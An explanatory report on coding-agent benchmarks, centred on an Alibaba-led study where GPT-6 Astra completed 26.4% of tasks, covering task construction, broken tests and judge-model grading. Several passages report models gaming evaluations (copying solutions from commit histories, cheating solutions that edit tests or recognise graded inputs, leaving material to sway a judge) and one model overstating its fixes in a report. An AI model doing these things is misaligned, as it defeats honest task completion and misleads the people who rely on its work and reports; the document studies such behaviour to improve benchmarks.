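# The Alibaba-led coding benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra fully completed 26.4% of tasks

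## What the study tested and what it found

In November 2026, researchers from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and several Asian universities published a test of how well AI models modify software. They tried ten models on 273 complex modification tasks. Some models were commercial and others were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first. On average, it met 69.9% of the conditions for a finished change, and it met all of them on 26.4% of the tasks, or about 72.

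The best of the ten models met most of a typical task's requirements, but it left something missing or broken in about three out of four tasks. Both can be true because a task with many requirements gives a model many chances to miss one.

Only these headline results are available here, so this report leaves out the paper's title, its authors' names, the origin of its tasks and its grading method. Other teams published similar benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) in 2026, and their papers explain how a test of this kind works.

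### Agents, harnesses and repositories

A language model by itself only produces text. To change software, it needs a program called a harness, which lets it open and edit files, run commands and read the results. The harness also manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input and controls when a run ends. The model and harness together make a coding agent, which reads, edits and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is finished.

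The loop can repeat many times. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks from Toptal, which matches freelance engineers with clients, the median run took 33 to 166 steps, depending on the model. The number of steps had little relation to the score, so a long run isn't evidence of thorough work.

A benchmark score describes a model in a particular harness at a particular setting. The same model may perform differently in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in Anthropic's, Claude Code. *ShellBench* (2026), a study of whether model or harness matters more for everyday tasks, therefore lists the exact version of every harness it used and the reasoning effort it requested from each model. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Most of the models ran at low, medium and high effort.

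The agent works inside a repository, which contains all of a software project's files and the history of their changes. Each saved state in that history is called a commit. Benchmark builders tie each task to one commit so that every agent starts from identical files, even if the project's developers have since changed them. At the end, the agent submits a code change, which is the set of lines it added, removed or altered.

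Modifying a repository takes different skills from writing a new program. The agent has to find the few places that matter among hundreds or thousands of files, and a sensible edit in one of them can break something far away that wasn't part of the request. A grader checks for both kinds of failure with tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare its behavior with what is expected. Hidden tests are ones the agent cannot see while it works, and regression tests are ones that passed before the change and must still pass after it.

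Each acceptance criterion is a single checkable statement of what the finished change must do or must not break. One criterion may need several tests, and some need a reader's judgment because no test can settle them.

### One invented task, from request to grade

In this invented example, a web shop has a repository of 1,400 files. The agent must let customers delete their own account from the settings page after entering their password, and keep the shop's records of past orders without the customer's name or address.

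The agent starts by searching for the code that defines an account. It finds that every order in the database points to a customer, so deleting a customer would leave orders pointing to nothing. It decides to blank out the personal details on the orders and then remove the account. It adds a button to the settings page, a function that checks the password, and a function that deletes the account. Then it runs the repository's existing tests, and one fails because the monthly sales report requires every order to have a customer. The agent fixes the report, reruns the tests, which pass, and states that account deletion works.

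The harness ends the run. The grader takes the changed repository and checks it against seven criteria that the agent never saw:

1. A customer who enters the right password can delete the account.
2. A wrong password leaves the account as it was.
3. After deletion, nobody can use the account, including on a phone that was already logged in.
4. Past orders remain, with the name and address removed.
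5. The customer's email address is gone from the newsletter list.
6. The monthly sales report shows the same totals as before.
7. Other customers can still log in and buy things.

The hidden test for the fourth criterion creates a customer, places an order for a lamp, deletes the account and reads the order back from the database. The order must still exist, with the right price and empty name and address fields. Regression tests check the last two criteria. The agent broke the sixth while working but then fixed it, and was not penalized because only the final state counts.

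The submission fails the third and fifth criteria. The phone stays logged in because the shop keeps a separate record of active sessions, which the agent never looked for. The newsletter keeps arriving because the mailing list has its own copy of every address. If all seven criteria count equally, the submission scores five out of seven, or 71%. It still does not count as a completed task.

One could object that the fifth criterion is unfair because the request never mentioned a newsletter, so the agent did what it was told and the grader added a requirement afterwards. One could also reply that a customer who deletes an account plainly expects the mail to stop, and that any engineer who knew the shop would have checked. Benchmark builders disagree about how much a request leaves to common sense. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI,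 leaves its requests underspecified on purpose, because requests at work usually are. Its 60 tasks have 1,287 criteria, about 21 per task. More than half of the criteria that decide whether an attempt passes concern something other than whether the code functions correctly. The benchmark also checks for truthful reporting. In the invented shop, one such criterion might be whether the agent admitted in its closing message that it had never looked at the mailing list.

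The grader can also be wrong, but benchmark builders can catch the worst errors with little effort. They run the checks on a reference solution, which is a change known to be correct. If it fails, the task is impossible or the check is broken. They can also run the checks on the untouched starting files, where the checks for the new behaviour should fail. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must first clarify what a client wants, reports that across its 100 tasks, none of the 512 requirements passed at the start and the reference versions passed every test.

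### From SWE-bench to harder tasks

Grading a repository change with tests goes back to SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published in 2023. They collected 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, all of which human developers had since resolved. For each report, they restored the repository to its state before the fix, gave a model the report, and asked for a change. They then ran the tests that came with the human fix. Tests that used to fail had to pass, and tests that used to pass had to keep passing. This design saved work because the developers had already written the fixes and tests. The best model in the original paper resolved about 2% of the problems. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible as written, and in August 2024 OpenAI released a screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard figure in announcements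 of new models. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 for two reasons, given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some tests were flawed, either because they were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions or because they checked for requirements missing from the report. Material from the benchmark had also leaked into the models' training. Over time models came close to 100% on SWE-bench and its variants, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which lists the same leak as a possible cause. Meanwhile, people had begun to give agents longer jobs with vaguer instructions, which a set of bug reports could not represent.

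*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sorts coding benchmarks into four main groups: repairing an issue in an existing repository, working in a command-line terminal, completing very long tasks of mixed types, and building a whole program or library from scratch. The Alibaba-led study's tasks involve modifying software, so they are closest to the first group, which includes SWE-bench.

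Its 273 tasks are a respectable number for 2026. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) lists the coding benchmarks that appear in the model cards and evaluation reports for three leading models, GPT-6 Astra among them. Some of the sizes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | 36 |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | 18 |
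| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 |

A benchmark's size depends on the number of results per task as well as the number of tasks. SWE-bench gave one result per task, solved or unsolved. A benchmark with separate acceptance criteria gives many, which takes more work per task and reveals more about each attempt. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, a practising engineer writes each change request, and the grader gives partial credit for weighted criteria. The grader also applies a few absolute conditions, for faults that would make a project's maintainer refuse the change. Such results can be summarised by the share of criteria met or the share of tasks finished, and the Alibaba-led study has a headline figure for each.

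### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, computer use, cybersecurity, science and several other fields. In the section on coding, it called the model "the best model for software engineering to date."

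OpenAI says earlier models sometimes mistook a new instruction in the middle of a task for a new goal, and lost track of the original request or of limits set earlier. Astra, it says, follows the new instruction while keeping to the earlier ones. If that is right, it should help Astra meet more of a long list of criteria, and its first-place score of 69.9% is consistent with that. But the score is weak evidence for the claim, because the headline figures don't show which criteria Astra met or why the other models missed theirs.

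Outside testers ranked Astra lower than OpenAI did. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model, running in Codex, 67 points on the firm's index of coding agents. This tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and put it three points behind the newer Claude Fable 5.1, which ran in Claude Code. Astra's clearer advantage was efficiency. It used a third as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also running in Codex, and cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5. But Astra's price per token was two and a half times Sol's, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so a run at maximum effort cost about the same with either model. Astra scored two points higher than Sol.

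The research group Epoch AI found a similar ranking for software engineering using its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that Astra led the overall index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and that much of this lead came from mathematics. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164.

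These results don't contradict the Alibaba-led one. The gaps are small, the tasks differ, and a first place among ten models depends on which other nine took part. But Astra's first place applies to one test, and Astra came second on other respectable measures that same autumn.

The 69.9% and 26.4% results are also specific to the September version of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to the references in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper on why coding agents still need supervision. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were also in use, and both are among the models in *ShellBench*. Only a new run could show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the same 273 tasks.

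## How the coding tasks were built and checked

Benchmark builders who need a few hundred modification tasks can take them from the history of existing projects or pay engineers to write new ones. Collecting tasks from project history takes little work and yields changes that somebody wanted, but the answers are usually public. Builders can keep the answers to new tasks private, though writing those tasks takes much more labour. With either method, they have to make sure that a competent agent could finish each task.

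### Tasks from a project's history

Alibaba researchers built an earlier benchmark from the history of existing projects. For *SWE-CI*, a joint project with Sun Yat-sen University and Skylenage, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched all the Python repositories on GitHub. They kept the 4,923 projects that had at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), a set of tests and a permissive licence.

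The team searched each project's history for stretches during which its dependencies, the outside software it needs to run, stayed the same, so that one installed environment could serve for both ends of the stretch. The code at the start became the agent's starting point, and the code at the end became the target. Dropping stretches with fewer than 1,000 changed lines left 8,311 pairs. A program then tried to build the environment for each pair and run the target's tests in it, which worked for 1,458. Two more filters removed pairs whose tests would not start on the older code and pairs whose versions differed by fewer than five passing tests, leaving 137. The team took the 100 with the longest histories. On average, 233 days and 71 commits separate the start from the target.

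No single written request exists for 71 commits' worth of work, so in SWE-CI a model writes the requests. One agent, the "architect", reads the failing tests and the code and lists up to five urgent requirements in plain language. Another agent, the "programmer", carries them out. The cycle repeats up to 20 times, normally with the same model in both roles. This design can show whether an agent's early choices make its later work harder, which a test with a single request can't. However, the requests depend on the model under test, so a model that writes poor requirements makes its own programming harder, and no two models do quite the same task.

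*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also mined project histories, but it fixed the wording of each request in advance, so every agent reads the same text. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the tests that the developers had added, using commit messages and problem reports as aids.

There is good evidence that mined tasks are possible, because the developers did the work themselves. But there is also a high risk that models have already seen the solutions, because companies train models on popular, long-maintained GitHub projects, and the finished code is in the project's public history.

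### Tasks from engineers

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Toptal asked engineers to write change requests for codebases they knew well. They could propose a change they had once made or wished for, or take an unresolved problem report and solve it. Toptal forbade tasks based on bugs that someone had already fixed in public. Of the final 100 tasks, 98 are new changes to open-source projects with no code added beforehand. One starts from a copy of SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, with about 250 lines added, and one uses a payments system owned by the engineer who wrote the task.

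Each task's author first drafted a proposal that named the exact commit, the request and a plan for grading. A reviewer had to approve the draft before the author could build the task. The author then wrote a reference solution and a grader, confirmed that the solution scored 100% and the untouched repository 0%, and ran Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. If all five runs scored zero, the author had to investigate, since a broken grader produces the same result as a very hard task. A senior engineer checked every task before release. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final 100 tasks come from only 17 of them.

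Toptal also had a rule about difficulty: "Difficulty must come from reasoning, never from withheld information." A task may require an agent to work out an unwritten project convention, because the agent can infer it from the code. A task must not depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository, or accept only one implementation when the request gives no hint of it.

Nobody had published the solutions, so no model could have memorised them. Toptal keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private, and it found no duplicates when it compared all 100 with 499,647 task records from 93 public benchmarks. The starting code for 82 of the tasks dates from August or September 2026. Models have probably trained on older versions of the same projects, so the surrounding code may resemble their training data even where the change is new.

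Neither route is clearly more realistic. A Toptal request reads like one a senior engineer would assign to a colleague, but no project adopted the reference solution, so the task's author and a few reviewers decided what a good change looks like. Real projects adopted the changes in SWE-CI, but no development team receives its work as a summary of tests from a later version of the code.

The difference in human effort is clearer. Automated filters can sift thousands of repositories, while each Toptal task required an author, a reviewer and a senior engineer. That probably explains why benchmarks with hand-written tasks, such as DeepSWE, tend to be much smaller than mined ones such as SWE-bench Pro.

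Some builders combine the two approaches. The tasks in *GameSWE* (2026) involve mods, which are add-ons that players write for video games. To make a repair task, the builders took a working mod and either undid an old fix or added a new bug. The working version serves as the reference solution, but it is public. They began with 100 candidates for repair tasks and 150 for new features. After testing them in the running games and discarding those that were broken or much too hard or easy, they kept all 100 repair tasks but only 50 feature tasks. Sound feature tasks seem to be much harder to create than repair tasks.

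### What makes a task complex

Benchmark builders usually describe a task's complexity by its size. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* figures below are medians, and the others are the per-task figures given in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

| Benchmark | Words in the request | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 189 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 462 | 170 |
| DeepSWE | 302 | 701 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 148 | 471 |

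A typical Toptal request is shorter than one in SWE-bench Verified but requires more than thirty times as much code. The agent has to work out the missing details by reading the project.

The number of files a task changes also matters. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) reports that 86% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified change a single file. Its own 170 tasks involve refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, and 30% of them change more than ten files. In *CrossSWE* (2026), whose 171 tasks each require coordinated changes in several repositories, 56.1% change more than ten files.

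One of the ProMax tasks comes from F'Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. Its files used to load shared definitions from one very large header file. The developers replaced that header with a new entry point, and the agent has to move 244 files over to it, including hardware drivers, operating-system layers, build settings and the programs that generate other code. The software must behave exactly as it did before. Most of the edits are probably simple. The difficulty is finding all of them, since one file that still depends on the old header may stop the whole framework from building.

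The median reference solution in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* touches only 4.5 files. Toptal tried to make the tasks difficult by asking their authors to combine two kinds of work, such as making something faster while preserving how it handles errors, because it had found that tasks with only one kind were usually too easy. So "complex" may mean that a change spans many files or that its parts constrain each other, and a line count doesn't distinguish the two.

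### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. One group used AI agents to inspect each repository and run its tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other group, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter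 had passed, so any faults it missed would raise the share.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types: overly strict tests, tests that enforced requirements missing from the request, tests that accepted incomplete work, and a few requests that misled the agent. The first two were already known from SWE-bench Verified. Many of these faults arise because the tasks are mined from existing code changes. Developers write tests to confirm a particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make those tests work for someone who solves the problem differently.

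Months earlier, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned against it. The post reported an audit of 100 random tasks and quoted Claude's analyses of several. One task came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. It needed an operator that checks whether a value is *not* one of a list. The developers had mistakenly made the operator do the opposite and later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction. One of those tests checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true", but the test requires "false", so an agent passes only if it reproduces the developers' bug.

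The tests for a task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, are too lenient. The task is to let people register with an invitation but no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without removing the email requirement. Lenient tests were the most common fault that the post's author found. OpenAI's two reviews also differed most on this fault. The engineers chose leniency as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

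To guard against overly strict tests, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, with the details of the reference solution that an agent would need to pass. But the post's author found that these lists often went far beyond what the tests checked. They spare the agent some guessing and also settle design decisions that a working engineer would have to make.

By OpenAI's own numbers, models can pass some of the broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 105 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the entire benchmark, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

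### Vague requests and leaked answers

A vague request can still be fair. Some of the deliberately underspecified requests from Heiner and colleagues are as short as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?" Senior engineers wrote them, and most of the code comes from private production systems at three companies. Vagueness becomes unfair when the grader requires something that a competent engineer couldn't have inferred from the request and the code. OpenAI's reviewers used the same standard, and gave their agents the full repository so the agents could check whether nearby code resolved the ambiguity.

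To check whether the grading is fair, the same team runs several agents on each task many times. The attempts reveal reasonable responses that the task's author hadn't thought of, and tasks that only one agent has trouble with.

Unfair tests do more damage once the answers have leaked. When OpenAI explained why it dropped SWE-bench Verified, it reported that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had the information needed to pass the underspecified tests. Recall may be the only reliable way to pass an unfair test, whereas a model can pass a fair one by reasoning and so gains less from having seen the answer. Rising scores on unfair tests may therefore partly reflect how much of the benchmark the models have memorized.

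Models can also find answers inside the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Using private code would not have prevented this if the models could still read the later commits. Toptal hides all commits after the starting point and keeps the reference solution and grader in a folder the agent has no permission to open.

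### Choosing tasks because models fail them

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking the best models once their scores bunch together at the top. On DeepSWE, four models scored within 0.9 points of each other by October 2026. Builders respond by selecting harder tasks, and a simple way to find them is to see which tasks models fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results on a "HARD" subset of SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Toptal also selected its final 100 tasks for difficulty against current models.

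Keeping only the tasks that a model fails raises the share of impossible tasks, because models almost always fail those. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are impossible and a model fails 30% of the sound ones. Keeping only the failures leaves 285 sound tasks and 50 impossible ones, so the impossible share rises from 5% to 15%. With a better model that fails only 10% of the sound tasks, it rises to 34%. The problem therefore gets worse as models improve, unless the builders remove bad tasks before they select. The Beam subset excludes tasks judged ambiguous, which helps to the extent that the judgment was right.

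Choosing tasks because certain models failed them can also distort a ranking, since those models start at a disadvantage to models that weren't used in the selection. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing tasks by length of history, although a long history doesn't guarantee that the tests are fair.

### Checking that a task can be solved

Running the grader on a reference solution catches a grader that rejects everything, but it is less likely to catch overly strict tests, because the reference solution is often the implementation they were written for. The flipt task would pass this check, since the developers' faulty code passes their faulty test.

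Some benchmark builders check their graders against several versions of the solution. *SWE-Clar* used alternative programs that behaved correctly and others that deliberately violated one requirement per task. Its tests accepted all the correct programs and rejected the faulty ones. Toptal did this for part of its benchmark, supplying alternative valid solutions for 35 tasks and cheating solutions, such as ones that edit the tests or recognise the graded inputs, for 30. For the 65 tasks with no alternative solution on file, there is less evidence that the graders accept correct but unfamiliar work.

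Builders can also let models attempt a task without seeing the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did this for every request, and two models together solved 78%. For the rest, its builders looked for behaviour that the tests required but the request didn't mention, then either rewrote the request or kept it because they judged it hard but fair. Models from three families also had to accept the final wording. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four coding models attempted the candidates that had passed an earlier review, and the final set contained 61 tasks.

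If a model succeeds without having seen the answer, the request probably contains enough information. A failure is much harder to interpret. On the hardest Toptal task, involving the CirC compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The reference solution earned full marks, so the task is possible for someone who knows what the author had in mind. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the task is extremely difficult or the grader is too strict.

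### The effect on the full completion rate

Impossible tasks limit the share of a benchmark that any model can finish. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 70%. A model's rate on the possible tasks alone is its reported rate divided by the share of tasks that are possible.

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, GPT-6 Astra's score of 26.4% would mean that it completed about 31% of the possible ones. That figure would rise to 35% if 24% of the tasks were impossible, and to 38% if 30% were. These corrections are large, but they would still leave most of the failures unexplained. Impossible tasks could account for all the failures only if they made up nearly three quarters of the 273 tasks, a far larger share than the audits of SWE-bench Pro found. Lenient checks would have the opposite effect, raising the score by counting unfinished work as complete.

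Separate acceptance criteria make the full completion rate more sensitive to errors, because a single faulty criterion can make a task impossible to complete. Suppose that 1% of criteria are faulty in this way and that the faults fall at random. Nearly 10% of tasks would be impossible to complete with ten criteria per task, the median in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and 19% with 21, the average in the benchmark by Heiner and colleagues. In either case, the average share of criteria met would fall by at most one percentage point.

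## How a submission is graded against acceptance criteria

When the agent stops, the grader has the changed repository, a record of the agent's work and a list of criteria. It can check the criteria with hidden tests, a judge model (a language model that decides whether a submission meets a criterion), or both. The benchmark also needs a pass rule, which sets how many criteria a submission can miss and still count as completing the task.

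### Hidden tests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* grades submissions with tests alone. The agent works in one container (an isolated software environment), and the grader runs in another, where it receives only the code the agent committed. For each request, the grader uses two lists of tests from the project's developers, one for the new behaviour and one for regressions. The benchmark's builders ran the tests three times before the developers' change and three times after it to exclude any with inconsistent results.

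A submission passes only if every test on both lists has the result "passed". A test that crashes, is skipped or is missing counts as a failure. Otherwise, code that stopped a test from running could pass.

The median request has 2 tests for new behaviour and 45 regression tests. An agent that changed nothing would pass all the regression tests, which make up 96% of the total. BOBA therefore gives no partial credit within a request.

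Regression tests can inflate a score that gives partial credit. In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of model and harness on taking over a project partway through. Even when the researchers supplied the correct target state, agents passed the tests for the requested change only 9.01% of the time, but 96.40% of the submissions built successfully and 90.99% passed the regression tests. These three rates average 65%, although only 8.11% of the submissions passed everything. The average can therefore be high when very little work is finished, if many of the checks only require the agent not to break what already works. In the invented web shop, an untouched repository would meet at least the last two of the seven criteria and score at least 29%.

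Tests take little compute to run and usually produce the same result every time, but they can only check requirements that can be written as a program. *SWE-Clar* leaves out design tasks that are hard to evaluate objectively. Tests of a program's behaviour also don't show whether the code is readable or whether the agent described its work truthfully.

Writing good tests is difficult even for models that write good code. In a BOBA side experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and those tests passed the correct human solution in only 30% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. This matters because benchmark builders now use models to write hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra helped write SWE-Clar's hidden tests, which is a good reason for that benchmark's trials with alternative correct programs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* ran similar trials on selected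 tasks.

A broken test can also accept wrong outputs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a faulty setup left the test with no correct answer to compare against. The test accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. After the repair, the average pass rate on the task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### A judge model with a written list

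Heiner and colleagues use a judge model to grade sudo L7 because its requests are open-ended and sometimes the best response is to write no code. When the agent finishes, a program saves the record of the session and every change since the starting commit. For 44 of the 60 tasks, it also runs automatic checks, usually the repository's own tests.

The judge is GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex at high reasoning effort. It receives the criteria, the test results as evidence, and the task author's notes explaining the relevant parts of the code. It can read the code, run it and, for some tasks, open the application in a browser. It then marks each criterion as a pass, a partial or a fail, and cites its evidence. Each task has 7 to 57 criteria.

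The team keeps the real criteria secret but published an invented example. In the example, a company receives automatic messages from its partners, who resend any message that the company fails to process. A user asks the agent to confirm receipt of the failed messages too, so that the partners stop resending them. Following this request literally could lose those messages for good. The agent meets the criterion if it stores each message before confirming receipt, queues failed messages for another try, or does what the user asked and warns that messages may be lost. A test written for one of these designs might reject the others, and an ordinary software test couldn't assess the warning.

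Grading takes place in the same container the agent used, so an agent could leave something behind to influence the judge. To prevent this, the system copies in the criteria only after the agent's turn, stops any programs the agent left running, and ignores instruction files in the workspace. The judge also sees the agent's changes next to the test results, so it can detect if the agent rewrote the tests.

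### One submission, two grading errors

Suppose another agent attempts account deletion in the web shop and, on past orders, replaces the customer's name with "Deleted customer" and empties the address. This meets the fourth criterion, because the customer's name and address are gone. But the hidden test passes only if the name field is empty, so it rejects a valid solution. A judge model that looked at the order would probably accept the solution.

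The third criterion covers phones that are already logged in. The agent adds a call to the shop's function for ending a customer's sessions, but puts it after the line that deletes the account. The function can't find the account, so it stops without an error and the phone stays logged in. A judge that only reads the code may accept the call because it has the right name and is in a plausible place. A test that logs in on two devices and deletes the account from one would catch the bug.

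The builders could fix the test by having it check that the old name is gone, whatever has replaced it. They could make the judge more reliable by requiring it to run the code.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, requires evidence for every verdict. Agents build web applications from a written specification. The judge, GPT-5.5, then operates each application in a browser and attaches screenshots or other records to its verdicts. A simple program checks that the evidence is the right kind for each criterion. Reading the code isn't enough for a criterion about behaviour. If the evidence is missing or unsuitable, the judge gets up to three more rounds to supply it, and if it still fails to, the criterion scores zero. The program can't check whether the judge interpreted the evidence correctly, so a misread screenshot can still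 produce a wrong verdict.

Builders can combine tests and judgment in other proportions. In sudo L7, the judge decides every verdict, even when a test has already given a clear result. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* relies more on tests, checking most of its weighted criteria by running code. This reduces the risk of a judge's mistakes but increases the risk of overly strict tests like the one in the shop example.

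### Which criteria can fail a submission

The pass rule behind GPT-6 Astra's 26.4% requires an attempt to meet every criterion, whereas sudo L7 requires only the criteria it labels "crux" or "critical". The 69 crux criteria are the point of their tasks, and missing any of the 305 critical ones ruins the work. Each task has about six of these required criteria on average, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass. A criterion that is only partly met counts as missed.

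An attempt can't fail because of the other 913 criteria, so an agent could in principle pass while missing most of the list. The judge doesn't know which criteria are decisive, because the system applies the labels after grading. This keeps the judge from being more lenient or strict on those criteria, and lets the team rescore old attempts under a different rule without grading them again.

Under this rule, a submission can fail because of one false statement, even if much of its work is good. In one task, the agent must make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added, and what it couldn't fix without the actual data. Of the benchmark's 90 criteria on truthful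 reporting, 66 are decisive, and they appear in 48 of the 60 tasks.

Working code can also be the wrong response. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Opus 5.5 built one, with 267 tests passing, but the app already had that feature and ended up with two systems for the same job. Under the criteria, an agent gets credit for pointing to the existing feature and asking what the user needs.

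GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1% of its attempts at sudo L7, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2%. Astra's score is close to its 26.4% in the Alibaba-led study, but the similarity means little because the two scores measure different things.

Each of JoyFrontBench's 100 problems consists of several smaller tasks, which have their own criteria. A criterion is mandatory if the application's main function depends on it, and any task with a mandatory criterion is a core task. To pass a core task, the application must meet all of that task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The application succeeds only if it runs and passes every core task.

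Two of the failures that Qiao and colleagues describe show why they use both conditions. A financial dashboard had an average task score of 90.48%, but when the judge entered a negative transfer amount, the dashboard made it positive and went on to the confirmation page. Valid transfers also failed to update the budget. An animation of an octopus playing the drums met every mandatory criterion but fell below 80% on two core tasks, partly because the drums didn't respond in time with the sticks.

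The five models in the study had an average task score of 87.69% but an average success rate of only 51.52%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best task score, while Qwen3.8 Max had the best success rate. The top three success rates were within two percentage points, so the difference in ranking may be due to chance.

The 80% threshold also has a large effect. On the 30 problems that the team used to choose it, the average success rate was 58.22% with a threshold of 75%, 50.89% with 80%, and 44.89% with 90%. Many core tasks have so few criteria that a small change in the threshold changes how many an application may miss. For example, an application that meets three of four criteria scores 75%, which passes at the lowest threshold but fails at the other two. At 80%, an application must meet every criterion to pass 86.6% of core tasks.

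### How often judges agree with people

Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate judge models with software engineers. On five tasks, two engineers labelled the same attempts, giving 293 verdicts on individual criteria. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of them, and the models agreed with the first on 85% or 86%.

That is encouraging, but the design probably favoured agreement, because when the three models were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before confirming or overturning it. The published figures also leave out GPT-6 Sol, the judge the benchmark uses. The team chose it after an internal comparison found it about as good as more expensive judges.

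The engineers also said which of two attempts at a task they preferred. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13, and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Astra may be worse at judging a whole attempt than at applying individual criteria, but 15 pairs are too few to be sure.

The judge in JoyFrontBench agreed with human evaluators on 83.47% of 726 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.651, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans worked without the judge's help, and a third person settled their disagreements, so this is in some ways the cleaner check. But it covers only individual criteria, and the team hasn't directly checked whether people would accept the same applications as a whole.

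Small errors on single criteria can add up under a strict pass rule. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a submission meets, and its errors are independent, it would fail about 26% of flawless submissions on tasks with six decisive criteria. Wrongly passing a criterion matters less often, because it changes the result only if all the other decisive criteria also pass. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often can therefore make strong agents look worse than they are.

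### Models that review code without a list

BOBA's builders also tested whether models could tell finished code that works from finished code that doesn't. They took 109 wrong solutions by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct solution by the same model to the same request. The hidden tests determined which was which. The same ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions without knowing who had written them, and accepted or rejected each one. Some of the results:

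| Reviewer | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

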